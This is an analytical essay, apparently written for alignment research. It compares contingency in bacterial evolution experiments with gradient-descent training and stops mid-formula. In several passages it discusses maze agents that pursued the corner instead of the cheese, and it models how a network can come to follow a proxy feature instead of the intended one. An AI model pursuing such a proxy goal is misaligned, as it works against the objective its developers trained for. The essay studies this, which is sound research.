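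Then, after about 31,500 generations, a cell in one population accidentally duplicated a stretch of its DNA. The duplication placed a gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present, which let the cell feed on citrate. Further mutations improved this ability, and by about 33,000 generations the flask was visibly cloudier than the others. No other population has evolved the ability since, as Minnich and Hovde (2025) acknowledge in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

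Zachary Blount, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, tested whether this population had simply been lucky. The laboratory freezes living samples of every population about every 500 generations, so Blount could restart evolution from clones of different ages. If the population had only gained a rare mutation that any of the others could have gained, the clone's age should have made no difference. Blount reports in American Scientist that he tested more than 40 trillion cells over the better part of three years. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's history had raised the odds by then.

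The odds of citrate use evolving did not improve steadily over time. Leon and colleagues inserted an active copy of the transporter gene into clones from many stages of the population's history. In the original ancestor it raised fitness by about 1%, although that is close to the smallest difference their method can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later clones, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. In the lineage where the ability finally took hold, it raised fitness by a little over 2%. So the trait may have been slightly useful from the beginning, but early on any cell that had it would have competed with rivals that had much more valuable mutations for using glucose. To take hold, citrate use needed both earlier mutations that kept it useful and weaker competition.

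Other microbiologists have questioned how contingent the trait is. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, selected directly for growth on citrate and got it quickly. Responding to evidence of this kind, Blount and colleagues argue that such mutants appear only under prolonged, intense and focused selection, which the bacteria in Lenski's flasks never faced. Both points seem sound. Citrate use was highly contingent in a broth where cells could do well by getting better at using glucose, and much less contingent where selection favored little besides citrate use.

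### Does the selected function always converge?

These experiments suggest that the function researchers select for tends to converge, while the underlying mechanism and the traits nobody selected for vary. A survey of 51 studies by Blount and colleagues broadly supports this. Replicate populations usually respond in similar ways, but they differ more in traits other than fitness, and more still in their genes. Lenski's 12 populations have reached very similar fitness on glucose but differ considerably on other foods. A virus experiment, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, also fits this pattern.

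Part of the pattern comes from how researchers describe their results. With two possible partners, a protein has only four possible binding outcomes but an enormous number of possible sequences, so binding would look more repeatable than sequence in almost any experiment. The mechanism also looks repeatable when it is described more broadly. In Xie and colleagues' proteins, every site that mutated in more than one replicate either touched the binding partner or lay in a part of the protein that did. Researchers also can't examine the failures, because a virus that cannot bind the right partner leaves no descendants.

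Some populations fail to evolve the function they are selected for. When Xie and colleagues selected for proteins that bound NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's natural history, human MCL-1 evolved it readily. Two evolved versions of BCL-2 died out under the same selection, even though they started out binding both partners, just as MCL-1 does. Their sequences apparently gave them no route to the new function. Populations with the same starting point can also diverge. Blount and colleagues cite an experiment in which five replicate populations of algae, growing with extra carbon dioxide, responded in two starkly different ways.

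*Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh et al., 2023) found that a population's history can affect how well it adapts as well as which genes mutate. The experiment used bacteria that had already adapted to 42.2 °C, usually through a mutation in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *rho*. The researchers chose five founders of each type, started six populations from each founder, and kept them at 19 °C for 1,000 generations. The two types started with similar average fitness at 19 °C. By the end, the *rho* populations were on average 6.4% fitter at that temperature than the original ancestor, and the *rpoB* populations only 1.0% fitter. Bacteria with different histories also acquired their new mutations in different sets of genes.

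The same experiment allows an unusually direct comparison between traits under selection and traits that were not. When the team competed the evolved populations against their own founders at 19 °C, the average relative fitness for each founder's descendants ranged from 1.01 to 1.15. At 42.2 °C, where selection was no longer acting, it ranged from 0.52 to 1.04. The 0.52 comes from one founder's descendants, but even without them the range is wider than at 19 °C.

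Genes do not always diverge, however. Batarseh and colleagues describe earlier experiments on *E. coli* and yeast in which history affected fitness but had no detectable influence on which mutations came next. Zion, Katz and Hershberg found far more repetition than usual in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024). In July 2015 they put bacteria into five flasks of rich broth and never fed them again, so the survivors have lived on the remains of dead cells. The team sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Outside lineages with unusually high mutation rates, about 88.5% of the mutations fell in 265 places, mostly genes, that had mutated in at least two of the five populations and that together make up about 5.7% of the genome. One mutation emerged early in all five flasks and was too rare to detect in any of them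 by day 127.

Even here, Zion and colleagues found signs of contingency. Mutations in about a third of the repeatedly mutated places were associated with mutations elsewhere, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some were useful only after others had occurred. This dependence is compatible with repeatable evolution, because epistasis makes evolution hard to repeat only when the earlier steps vary. If the first mutation happens in nearly every population, a later one that depends on it can too.

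Outside the laboratory, different outcomes may come from differences in environment rather than from chance or history. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, studied ten lineages of fish that had moved into springs rich in toxic hydrogen sulfide. Some pairs of lineages had converged much more than others in how active their genes were. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate had converged more, but close relatives had not converged more than distant ones. A biologist who classed all the springs as the same environment could easily have mistaken these differences for contingency.

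### Which of these does a goal resemble?

For the maze agents of Langosco and colleagues, reaching the cheese during training was the selected function, and heading for the corner was one mechanism that served it. Where the agents went once the cheese had moved was an unselected trait. A goal shows itself mostly in such cases, so it is more like a bacterium's fitness on a food it has never encountered than its fitness on glucose. Replicates converge on the selected function, but this is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems would converge on the same goals, and much better evidence that they would behave alike in training.

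But unselected traits do not always vary freely. Blount notes that many of Lenski's populations have lost the ability to grow on certain substances they no longer encounter. Xie and colleagues let human BCL-2 evolve under selection to keep binding BID, with no selection for or against binding NOXA. In all four replicates, between 0.1% and 1% of the viruses gained NOXA binding. The team sequenced 12 of these, three from each replicate, and 11 had the same mutation. It recurred because few changes to the protein could produce NOXA binding without disrupting BID binding.

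How much an unselected trait varies thus depends on how many mechanisms would serve the selected function and how easily the process reaches each one. In machine learning, that ease depends on inductive bias, which experiments on bacteria can't measure. But researchers can use the same experimental design with neural networks, with different random seeds as the replicates and different pretrained models as the starting points.

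Selecting on a trait can also remove its freedom to vary. When Xie and colleagues selected against NOXA binding instead of ignoring it, viruses that bound NOXA became about 100,000 times rarer. Similarly, training an agent on many mazes with the cheese away from the corner turns an unselected trait into a selected one. The agent's behaviour can still vary in situations the new mazes don't cover.

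## Under what assumptions are natural selection and gradient descent the same process?

Evidence about bacteria is relevant to AI only if training resembles evolution in whatever makes evolution contingent. The mathematical case for a close resemblance is that, if mutations are tiny and a few other conditions hold, natural selection moves a genome, on average, straight up the slope of fitness, as gradient ascent would. (Gradient ascent on fitness is the same as gradient descent on a loss equal to minus the fitness.) Biologists have used a related equation since the 1970s, and since 2020 several researchers have derived versions for neural networks.

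### A parent and its mutant

One proof from alignment research needs only a tiny population. A genome is a list of numbers, x, and a function f gives each genome a fitness score. In a simple version, a parent splits into two offspring. One is an exact copy, and the other carries a mutation ε, a list of small random numbers added to x. One of the two survives and becomes the next parent. The argument then goes as follows:

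1. The fitter offspring is more likely to survive. Let S(d) be the mutant's chance of surviving when its fitness exceeds its sibling's by d. This chance rises with d, and S(0) is 1/2.
2. Close to the parent, the fitness landscape is practically a flat slope, so a small mutation changes fitness by d ≈ ε · ∇f. This product is positive if the mutation points uphill, zero if it points sideways and negative if it points downhill.
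3. For small differences in fitness, S is practically a straight line, so S(d) ≈ 1/2 + c × d, where c measures how strict selection is.
4. The genome changes by ε if the mutant survives and stays the same otherwise. The average change is therefore the average of ε × (1/2 + c × ε · ∇f).
5. The ε/2 part averages to zero, because each mutation is exactly as likely as its opposite. The rest does not cancel, since uphill mutations survive more often than their downhill opposites.

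If the mutations have the same variance σ² in every direction, the result is

average change in x = c σ² ∇f

which is a step of gradient ascent with step size cσ².

We can treat the weight in the earlier one-weight model, with loss (w² − 1)², as a genome with a single number. Suppose fitness is minus the loss, w starts at 0.5, mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely, and c is 2. The upward mutation raises fitness by about 0.015 and survives 53% of the time, compared with 47% for the downward one. The average change in w is half of (0.53 − 0.47) × 0.01, or 0.0003. Gradient ascent on fitness, with step size cσ² = 0.0002 and a gradient of 1.5, also changes w by 0.0003.

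The average change is 0.0003 per generation, but an actual lineage moves up by 0.01 in 26.5% of generations, down by 0.01 in 23.5%, and doesn't move in the rest.

The proof rests on six assumptions, none of which is wholly true of living things:

1. The fitness function is fixed, so a genome has the same fitness whatever the season and whoever its competitors are.
2. The genome is a list of fixed length whose entries vary continuously, unlike DNA, which is a string of four chemical letters and can grow or shrink.
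3. Mutations are equally likely in all directions. If some directions are more common, the average step tilts towards them.
4. Mutations are infinitesimally small.
5. The population is one parent or two offspring.
6. Genes do not pass between lineages, either through recombination or by other routes.

The last two assumptions can be relaxed if mutations are so rare that each one spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears. The proof still works with a whole population in place of each individual. But many natural populations carry lots of mutations at once.

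For those populations, a second set of assumptions keeps the first four and adds free mixing, meaning that any mutation can eventually end up in the same genome as any other. Each mutation then either spreads to the whole population or disappears, and because all of them are tiny, their effects on fitness add up. On average, the mutations that spread sum to a step along the gradient. This argument is a sketch, not a full proof, and it assumes that the population doesn't split into separate species. Sex therefore helps restore the match between evolution and training, which is slightly surprising because it looks like one of the most obvious differences between them.

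### Lande's equation

Biologists came to gradients from a different direction, by asking how fast a measurable trait such as beak depth responds to selection. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, starts from a rule that animal breeders use:

response = h² × S

Here S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and the response is the amount by which the next generation exceeds it. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes (V_A divided by the total variance V_P). In nature there is no breeder to choose the parents, but S turns out to equal the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Substituting that into the rule gives

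response = V_A × (covariance / V_P)

and the part in brackets is the slope of a regression line of relative fitness on the trait. Suppose beak depth has a variance of 1 mm², of which 0.6 is additive, and the birds that breed have beaks 0.5 mm deeper than average. The slope is 0.5, and the next generation's beaks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 mm deeper.

The biologist Russell Lande extended this to many traits at once:

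Δz̄ = G β, where β = ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values, Δz̄ is its change over one generation, and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The selection gradient, β, lists how fast the logarithm of W̄ would rise with each average trait, so it points in the direction of steepest ascent. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between pairs of traits elsewhere.

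If G had the same small variance for every trait and no covariances, this would be ordinary gradient ascent, with that variance as the step size. Covariances can change both the direction and the size of the response. Suppose beak length and beak depth each have a genetic variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, because many genes affect both. If selection favours only longer beaks, with β = (0.1, 0), beaks get 0.1 longer but also 0.08 deeper. If it favours beaks that are both longer and deeper, with β = (0.1, 0.1), each trait grows by 0.18. If it favours longer, shallower beaks, with β = (0.1, −0.1), each trait changes by only 0.02, a ninth as much. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes the general pattern, in which the response is biased towards combinations of traits with plenty of genetic variation, and evolution can hardly move in directions that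 have none.

This is a kind of inductive bias that comes from the genes. In gradient descent, developers can choose the corresponding table, and many optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) use one that lengthens steps in some directions and shortens them in others.

Lande's equation makes its own simplifying assumptions. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* says the approach applies to infinite sexual populations in which a very large number of genes each have a tiny effect. The equation also describes changes in traits, while training adjusts weights, which are closer to genes. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, extends the equation to genes by assuming that a smooth map connects them to traits. Under that assumption, evolution is gradient ascent in a curved space where two genomes are close together if they produce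 similar organisms.

According to Vanchurin, the learning algorithm that evolution most resembles depends on how the geometry relates to the covariance of the random fluctuations in selection. If the two are unrelated, evolution behaves like plain stochastic gradient descent, and if the geometry follows the square root of the covariance, it behaves more like Adam, a popular optimizer. Nobody has measured this covariance directly, so even within this framework, we don't know which kind of gradient ascent evolution would be.

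### Mutating a neural network

The assumption of a continuous genome of fixed length, which is false for DNA, is true of neural networks. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that trains a network without calculating gradients. At each step it adds a small random number, with variance σ², to every weight. If the loss falls, the change stays. If the loss rises by an amount ΔU, the change stays with probability e^(−kΔU), where a larger k means stricter selection. In the limit of small mutations the weights follow

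rate of change of the weights = −(kσ²/2) ∇U + random noise of variance σ²

which is gradient descent on the loss U, with learning rate kσ²/2, plus noise. If the procedure never accepts a change that raises the loss, the weights still drift down the gradient, but the speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Neither result needs a population, since a single mutating network is enough. In simulations the correspondence also appeared with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

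The acceptance rule comes from physics, where it describes particles at a given temperature. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), starts instead from a model in population genetics. The model assumes that each organism has a single copy of its genome, selection is strong, and mutations are rare enough for each to succeed or fail on its own. Their algorithm tries N random changes to a network and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. They prove that on a smooth landscape, with small steps, the chosen change converges on average to the gradient step as N goes to infinity.

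Real cases are far from the infinite limit, however. In two dimensions, one random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. In 100 dimensions, the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues use gives less than one in 10^30, and even a small network has thousands of dimensions, one for each weight. They argue that a random change does not have to match the gradient, because networks with many spare weights can improve in many different directions. Gradient steps calculated from small mini-batches also point in widely different directions. With four examples per batch, the typical angle between two steps was about 80 degrees.

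To test this, Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits, trying only 20 random changes per step. After 800 steps it got over 60% right, compared with about 10% for guessing. This is good evidence that random mutation and selection can train a network, but weaker evidence that they take the same path as gradient descent, because the angles between helpful changes were statistically indistinguishable from the angles between random ones. A process can reduce error, and match the gradient on average, while nearly all of its movement is perpendicular to the gradient.

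### One equation for everything?

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms with one formula:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The change in the parameters, Δθ, is the sum of a force f (usually the gradient) rescaled by a matrix M, a bias b (such as momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier steps), and noise ξ. M is the covariance matrix of traits in natural selection, as in Lande's equation, and comes from the curvature of the function being optimized in Newton's method.

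The formula follows from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into two parts. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and the other half has 3, and the second half leaves three times as many offspring. The shift in proportions raises the average from 2 to 2.5. If every offspring's value is also 0.1 lower than its parent's, the average ends at 2.4. The split is arithmetic, so it holds for any population and any cause of the change. Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and amounts to a notation for dividing change into parts. It is useful for comparing algorithms, but it fits both highly contingent processes and processes that always end in the same place, so we cannot use it to determine which kind training is.

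Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law can label the parts of an optimizer without showing whether any evolutionary process would behave like it. Grimmer works in the other direction. The model is a very large asexual population with continuous genomes, random mutations of variance μ² in every direction, and fitness that does not depend on what competitors do. Within it, Grimmer follows one lineage, a small bell-shaped cloud of genomes with variance V:

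1. Selection moves the centre of the cloud by V times the gradient of log fitness. The variance therefore acts as the learning rate, and a lineage without variation does not respond to selection at all.
2. Mutation widens the cloud, adding μ² to its variance.
3. The cloud eventually becomes too wide for the approximation to work, so the modeller picks a narrower part of it at random and follows only that part from then on. If this removes an amount W of variance, the centre also jumps randomly, with the same variance W.

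The third step is genetic drift, and its size is not a free choice. It has to satisfy what Grimmer calls the noise relation:

W = μ² − (V_next − V_now)

If the learning rate is constant, the variance of the noise, W, must equal the mutation variance, μ². If the learning rate falls, W must be larger than μ² by the amount of the fall. For example, if μ² is 0.001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.008 in one generation, W must be 0.003. Since W cannot be negative, the learning rate can never rise by more than μ² in one generation.

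Stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving lineage if it satisfies the relation, and so do many of the more sophisticated optimizers, as long as the landscape is simple across the width of the cloud and the learning rate does not depend on the gradient at the current point. Adam needs some changes. Its momentum can keep moving the weights even where the gradient is zero, which selection cannot do, so in Grimmer's version momentum only amplifies an existing gradient.

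Of these results, Grimmer's comes closest to real population genetics and shows most precisely what real training lacks. Under the noise relation, a lower learning rate requires extra drift. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training but do not normally add drift, so an ordinary training run is more like a lineage evolving without drift.

### Is "equivalence" the right word?

One critic of the proof with the parent and the mutant thought the claimed equivalence did not mean much, because the noise in that model has a different distribution from the noise in stochastic gradient descent and the step sizes follow a different rule. The critic doubted that anyone could establish a stronger link than that both processes optimize locally and involve randomness.

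The critic also argued that a population spread across a saddle point will not stay together. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, so members of the population climb away on different sides. Landscapes with thousands of dimensions have many saddle points, so even a tightly packed population should soon break up into separate strands. It would then resemble many gradient descent runs, whereas training follows only one. The version of the proof with free mixing avoids this problem only by assuming that the population never splits.

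The researcher who devised the proof replied that the steps do point systematically up the local gradient, which is more than the critic allowed. Optimizers used in practice also alter the step size, and few people think that conclusions about AI depend on whether a developer used plain gradient descent or Adam. The researcher conceded that the proof does not match the distribution of the noise, but considered this a minor detail. Speciation is a real difference between evolution and training, but it has little bearing on what a single trained network will be like.

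The critic seems to be right about the word "equivalent", because two processes with the same average step and different noise are not equivalent. The reply is also right that the link is more than a loose resemblance. How much the mismatch matters depends on how the analogy is used. The exact noise makes little difference to the point that a process can select for one thing and produce systems that pursue another, and the person who devised the proof never thought this point needed mathematical support. The noise matters more for contingency, because it is one reason runs differ.

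### From one step to an outcome

In the one-weight model, noise can change the outcome. From w = 0.1, plain gradient descent with small steps always ends at 1. A lineage with the mutations and selection described earlier takes the same step on average, but about 29% of such lineages would cross the hump at 0 and reach −1 before reaching 1.

Smaller mutations would not change that figure. If the mutations were half the size, the lineage would need four times as many generations to cover the same distance, and the noise would add up to the same total. The same is true in the equation that Whitelam and colleagues derived, because the learning rate and the variance of the noise both contain σ², so only stricter selection makes the noise weaker relative to the slope. In stochastic gradient descent, by contrast, halving the step size roughly halves the mini-batch noise that builds up over a given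 distance, and with small enough steps nearly every run from 0.1 would end at 1. In the limit of infinitesimal steps, therefore, the two processes have the same average steps but different amounts of noise.

A related problem arises with results that hold on average over many runs, such as Whitelam and colleagues'. If 71% of lineages are near 1 and 29% are near −1, their average position is about 0.4, where there are hardly any lineages. An average like this hides the differences between runs, which we need to know to answer a question about contingency.

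In Grimmer's model, the population as a whole evolves deterministically, and only individual lineages drift. The population is so large that every possible mutation occurs in some individual, and a replay from the same start would go exactly the same way. Real populations are finite, and most possible mutations never occur.

Even if the noise matched perfectly, the outcome would still depend on the starting point and the landscape, as it does for gradient descent without noise in the one-weight model. Because the proofs apply to any smooth landscape, they don't show whether the landscapes of genomes and network weights have similar hills and valleys.

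The proofs also leave out epistasis, in which one mutation's effect depends on others. The second step of the argument treats the slope of the fitness landscape near the parent as constant, so the benefit of each mutation doesn't depend on the others. This makes a single step easy to calculate, but over thousands of steps the slope shifts as the genome changes, and a mutation that was useful at the start can become useless or harmful, as the *lac* mutation did in some populations of *E. coli*. Epistasis was the main reason that history mattered in those experiments.

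The table G in Lande's equation also changes. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, mutation and drift rotate it unpredictably within tens to hundreds of generations, even without selection. Two populations that start with the same traits and face the same selection can therefore come to respond differently.

None of these equations has a term for goals. Once a maze agent earns full reward in training, the gradient is practically zero, whether the agent is running to the corner or to the cheese. Mutation would keep changing a lineage in ways that don't affect fitness, so the lineage might drift from one goal to the other if a path of equally good networks connected them. Gradient descent without mini-batches would leave the agent with whichever goal it had learned first.

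## Does following a gradient instead of random mutation remove contingency?

Following a gradient removes the luck of which mutations occur, but other sources of contingency remain. A bacterial population has to wait for a useful mutation and usually loses it before it can spread. Gradient descent avoids both problems, but its result still depends on the network's initial weights, and in some networks a tiny difference in those weights almost entirely determines the result.

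### Waiting for a mutation, and losing it

When beneficial mutations are rare, the wait for the next one is random. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* models this wait with an exponential distribution of rate N × U, where N is the number of individuals and U is each individual's chance of gaining a beneficial mutation per generation. If N is a million and U is one in 100 million, the average wait is 100 generations, but one wait in ten is shorter than about 11 generations and one in ten is longer than about 230.

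The mutation then has to survive. Suppose each carrier leaves a random number of offspring, following a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, where s is the mutation's advantage. Let π be the probability that the mutation reaches fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole of a large population. It fails only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives

1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

For small π, the right-hand side is roughly 1 − (1 + s)π + (1 + s)²π²/2. Solving for π gives 2s/(1 + s)², or about 2s when s is small. A new mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has only about a 2% chance of fixation.

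This is Haldane's formula, and *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checked it by simulation. For each value of s, the simulation introduced a single mutant into a population of 250,000 and repeated this 200,000 times. The results followed 2s closely for small advantages. Most mutations that die out do so early, and according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, a mutation with a small advantage usually has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

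The exact probability of fixation depends on how much the number of offspring varies by chance. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule as 2s/ρ², where s is the selective advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. In the Moran process, where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a 1% advantage gives a fixation probability of about 1%, by the formula in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*.

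If 2% of beneficial mutations survive, a successful one appears on average once every 5,000 generations in the population of a million. A lost mutation can occur again, so bad luck usually only delays its spread. The delay affects the outcome if another mutation spreads in the meantime and makes the lost one useless.

### Which mutation comes first

Suppose two rare mutations could each spread. A mutation that occurs at rate μ per individual and has advantage s starts a successful spread at a rate of N × μ × 2s. The probability that mutation 1 succeeds first is therefore

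μ₁s₁ / (μ₁s₁ + μ₂s₂)

If two beneficial mutations arise equally often and have advantages of 1% and 2%, the weaker one spreads first a third of the time. When a mutation's effect depends on which others are present (epistasis), the first to spread can determine which later ones are useful.

*Cryptic phenotypic variation emerges rapidly during the adaptive evolution of a carbapenemase* (Dabos, Nedjari and Couce, 2025) describes a clear case of contingency in KPC-2, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down antibiotics. The original enzyme works poorly against the drug ceftazidime. The researchers randomly mutated its gene, selected the most resistant bacteria, and repeated this for up to four rounds. They identified 18 mutational trajectories, which fell into four groups according to where the first important mutation had occurred. Of the 35 sites that mutated, only six mutated in more than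 one group.

The groups ended with similar resistance to ceftazidime, but they differed in traits the team had not selected for. One group was consistently the most resistant to the other antibiotics tested, and the enzymes' efficiency at breaking down ceftazidime varied more than a thousandfold. To test for epistasis, Dabos and colleagues built every combination of four key mutations. Each mutation was beneficial in the original enzyme, but most became useless or harmful once others were present. In the first round, 13 of 22 colonies had mutated at the same site. The team added extra lines from the rarer groups, so the experiment is better evidence that the first mutation matters than of how often each group would arise.

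Epistasis can also make evolution more repeatable by blocking most routes. *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017) describes five mutations in another resistance enzyme, TEM-1. They could occur in 120 orders, but selection is expected to allow only 18, and most populations should follow between two and four of them. In *Initial mutations direct alternative pathways of protein evolution* (2011), most lines of TEM-1 acquired the same three mutations in the same order, but a few began with a different mutation. When the researchers restarted evolution from those unusual first mutations, the new lines consistently reached lower peaks of resistance, so the first step had a lasting effect.

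### How much more a gradient step gains

Gradient descent does not have to wait for the right change to turn up. To see how large an advantage this is, suppose a network has N weights, and a mutation adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each of them. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, splits such a mutation into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If the mutation is small, only the part along the gradient affects the loss. We can then compare it with a gradient step of equal length:

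1. The part along the gradient is a random number with standard deviation σ, however many weights the network has.
2. Half of all mutations point downhill. Those that do move an average of σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, in the downhill direction.
3. The whole mutation has a length of about σ√N, because the N squared changes average σ² each and so add up to about Nσ².
4. A gradient step of length σ√N moves that entire distance downhill. The helpful mutation therefore gains √(2/π)/√N times as much.

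With a million weights, √N is 1,000, so a random step that helps gains on average 0.8/1,000, or about 1/1,250, of what the gradient step gains. Including the half of mutations that fail lowers this to 1/2,500 per attempt. This agrees with the result of Whitelam and colleagues, in which a mutating network that rejects every harmful change moves downhill by an average of σ/√(2π) per attempt. Producing 1,000 offspring and keeping only the best raises progress per generation only about eightfold.

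Even on a constant slope, a lineage would therefore need about 1.6 million helpful mutations before it had moved as far downhill as sideways. Sideways movement barely changes the training loss, but it can change what the network does in situations training never covered.

The figure of 1/1,250 exaggerates the practical gap, since mutations need not be as short as gradient steps. A gradient step has to be short enough not to overshoot in the most sharply curved direction. Most directions in a neural network's landscape are nearly flat, so a mutation, which spreads its movement over all of them, can be much longer. Whitelam estimates that mutation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

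2π × (sum of all the curvatures) / (largest curvature)

If a million directions were all equally curved, this factor would be about 6 million. In neural networks, though, the kth largest curvature shrinks roughly as 1/k^a, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. The formula then gives a factor of about 470 when a is 0.8 and about 24 when a is 1.3. This estimate is rough because it treats the landscape as a fixed bowl, which real networks need not resemble. Speed also does not settle the question of contingency, because a slow process can end in the same place as a fast one.

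### Two features that training cannot tell apart

Suppose a model responds to two features, one that the developers intended and one that is a proxy for it, like the cheese and the corner in the maze experiment. Its response is a × (intended feature) + b × (proxy). In training the two features are always identical and the right response is equal to either of them, so the loss is

½(a + b − 1)²

Any weights a and b that sum to 1 give a perfect score. When the intended feature and the proxy differ, a model with a = 1 follows the intended feature, while one with b = 1 follows the proxy.

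First, let the weights evolve through rare, large mutations. Both start at 0, and each mutation raises one of them to 1. Whichever mutation spreads first lowers the loss from ½ to 0. The other mutation would then raise the sum to 2 and the loss back to ½, so selection removes it. If the two mutations are equally common, half the populations end up with the intended feature and half with the proxy. If the proxy's mutation is three times as common, three-quarters end up with the proxy.

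If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01 and gradient descent takes small steps, both weights rise at the same rate, r = 1 − a − b, which is the remaining error. The difference between them stays at 0.01, so they end nearly equal, at 0.505 and 0.495.

Deep networks have several layers, and a signal's effect depends on the product of the weights it passes through. Suppose, then, that each of the two weights is a product of two equal factors, so that a = u × u and b = v × v, with u starting at 0.02 and v at 0.01. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the factor it is multiplied by, which gives

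rate of change of u = r × u
rate of change of v = r × v

Both factors grow by the same percentage, so u remains twice as large as v, and a remains four times as large as b. Since the weights must sum to 1, they end at 0.8 and 0.2.

With three equal factors, a = u³ and b = v³, and each factor's gradient contains the product of the other two:

rate of change of u = r × u²
rate of change of v = r × v²

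Therefore 1/u and 1/v both fall at the rate r, and the difference between them stays at its starting value of 100 − 50 = 50. When training ends, u is practically 1, so 1/v is about 51 and v is about 0.0196. The proxy's weight, v³, is then about 0.0000075, and the intended feature has the rest. If v had started at 0.02 and u at 0.01, the final weights would have been swapped.

A much smaller head start is enough. If one factor starts at 0.01, the other needs to start only about 4% higher for its feature to end up with more than 99% of the total weight.

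*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice) derives the same pattern for parallel pathways that compete to carry the same feature. As the pathways get deeper, each feature usually concentrates in one of them, and simulations gave a similar result in nonlinear networks. Random differences between the pathways give one of them a head start in a finite network, but would average out in an infinitely wide one, where the pathways would share each feature equally. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) likewise reports that a more imbalanced initialisation of the faster of two pathways makes one pathway more likely to explain all the data.

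If developers trained many three-factor models from random starting weights, about half would rely on the intended feature and half on the proxy, the same split as with equally common mutations. But if they repeated a run from the same starting weights, gradient descent would give the same result, while mutation might not. In experimenters' terms, following the gradient removes one source of chance, but it preserves the effect of history in the two-factor model and greatly amplifies that effect in the three-factor model.

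What a network learns can depend on early training as well as on its starting weights. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) handicapped one of a network's two pathways for the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data), and the other pathway learned all the features. Applying the handicap later did not affect features the network had already learned. As with the first mutation in KPC-2, timing mattered because one solution reduced the pressure to develop another.

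### When the same feature wins every time

In the example, only luck gives either feature an advantage, but real features rarely start out so equal. Suppose the proxy's signal is twice as strong, so that the model's response in training is a + 2b, again with two factors per weight. The proxy's factors then grow at twice the percentage rate of the intended feature's. If all the factors start at 0.01, the proxy ends up supplying about 99.3% of the response. For the two features to contribute equally, the intended feature's factors would have to start ten times as large as the proxy's. With an advantage like this, the proxy would supply most of the response from nearly any ordinary random start.

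*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simplified network. A pathway that several tasks share always learns faster than one that handles only some of the inputs or outputs, so the shared pathway dominates. Competition between features can therefore make training more repeatable.

Gradient descent can still favor the wrong feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs after the researchers had made the dog pictures brighter and the cat pictures darker. The network classified the images by brightness alone. The paper introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a frequent feature slows or prevents the learning of a rarer one.

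Starvation occurs because examples that a classifier already gets right have less influence on its training. With the usual classification loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. If brightness alone reduces this probability from 50% to 0.1%, the example contributes only 1/500 as much as before, so the network learns little from it about ears or noses.

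A small change in the data can determine which features a network learns to use. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network to separate two groups of points. In one arrangement, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, and the network learned to use only horizontal position.

If the proxy is always easier to learn, training runs will vary little and will all have the same mismatch with the objective. If two features are about equally easy to learn, small random differences at the start of training could give different runs different goals. The equations allow both cases, so we can't use them to work out how often either happens in practice.

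### Large steps can undo a head start

All these calculations assume small steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that large steps can reverse the result. At the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the model's displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, the model jumps from side to side, landing farther from the bottom each time, until it reaches a flatter region.

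For two competing weights with L equal factors each, the formula that Kim and Lee derive gives a curvature of

λ = L × (a^(2 − 2/L) + b^(2 − 2/L))

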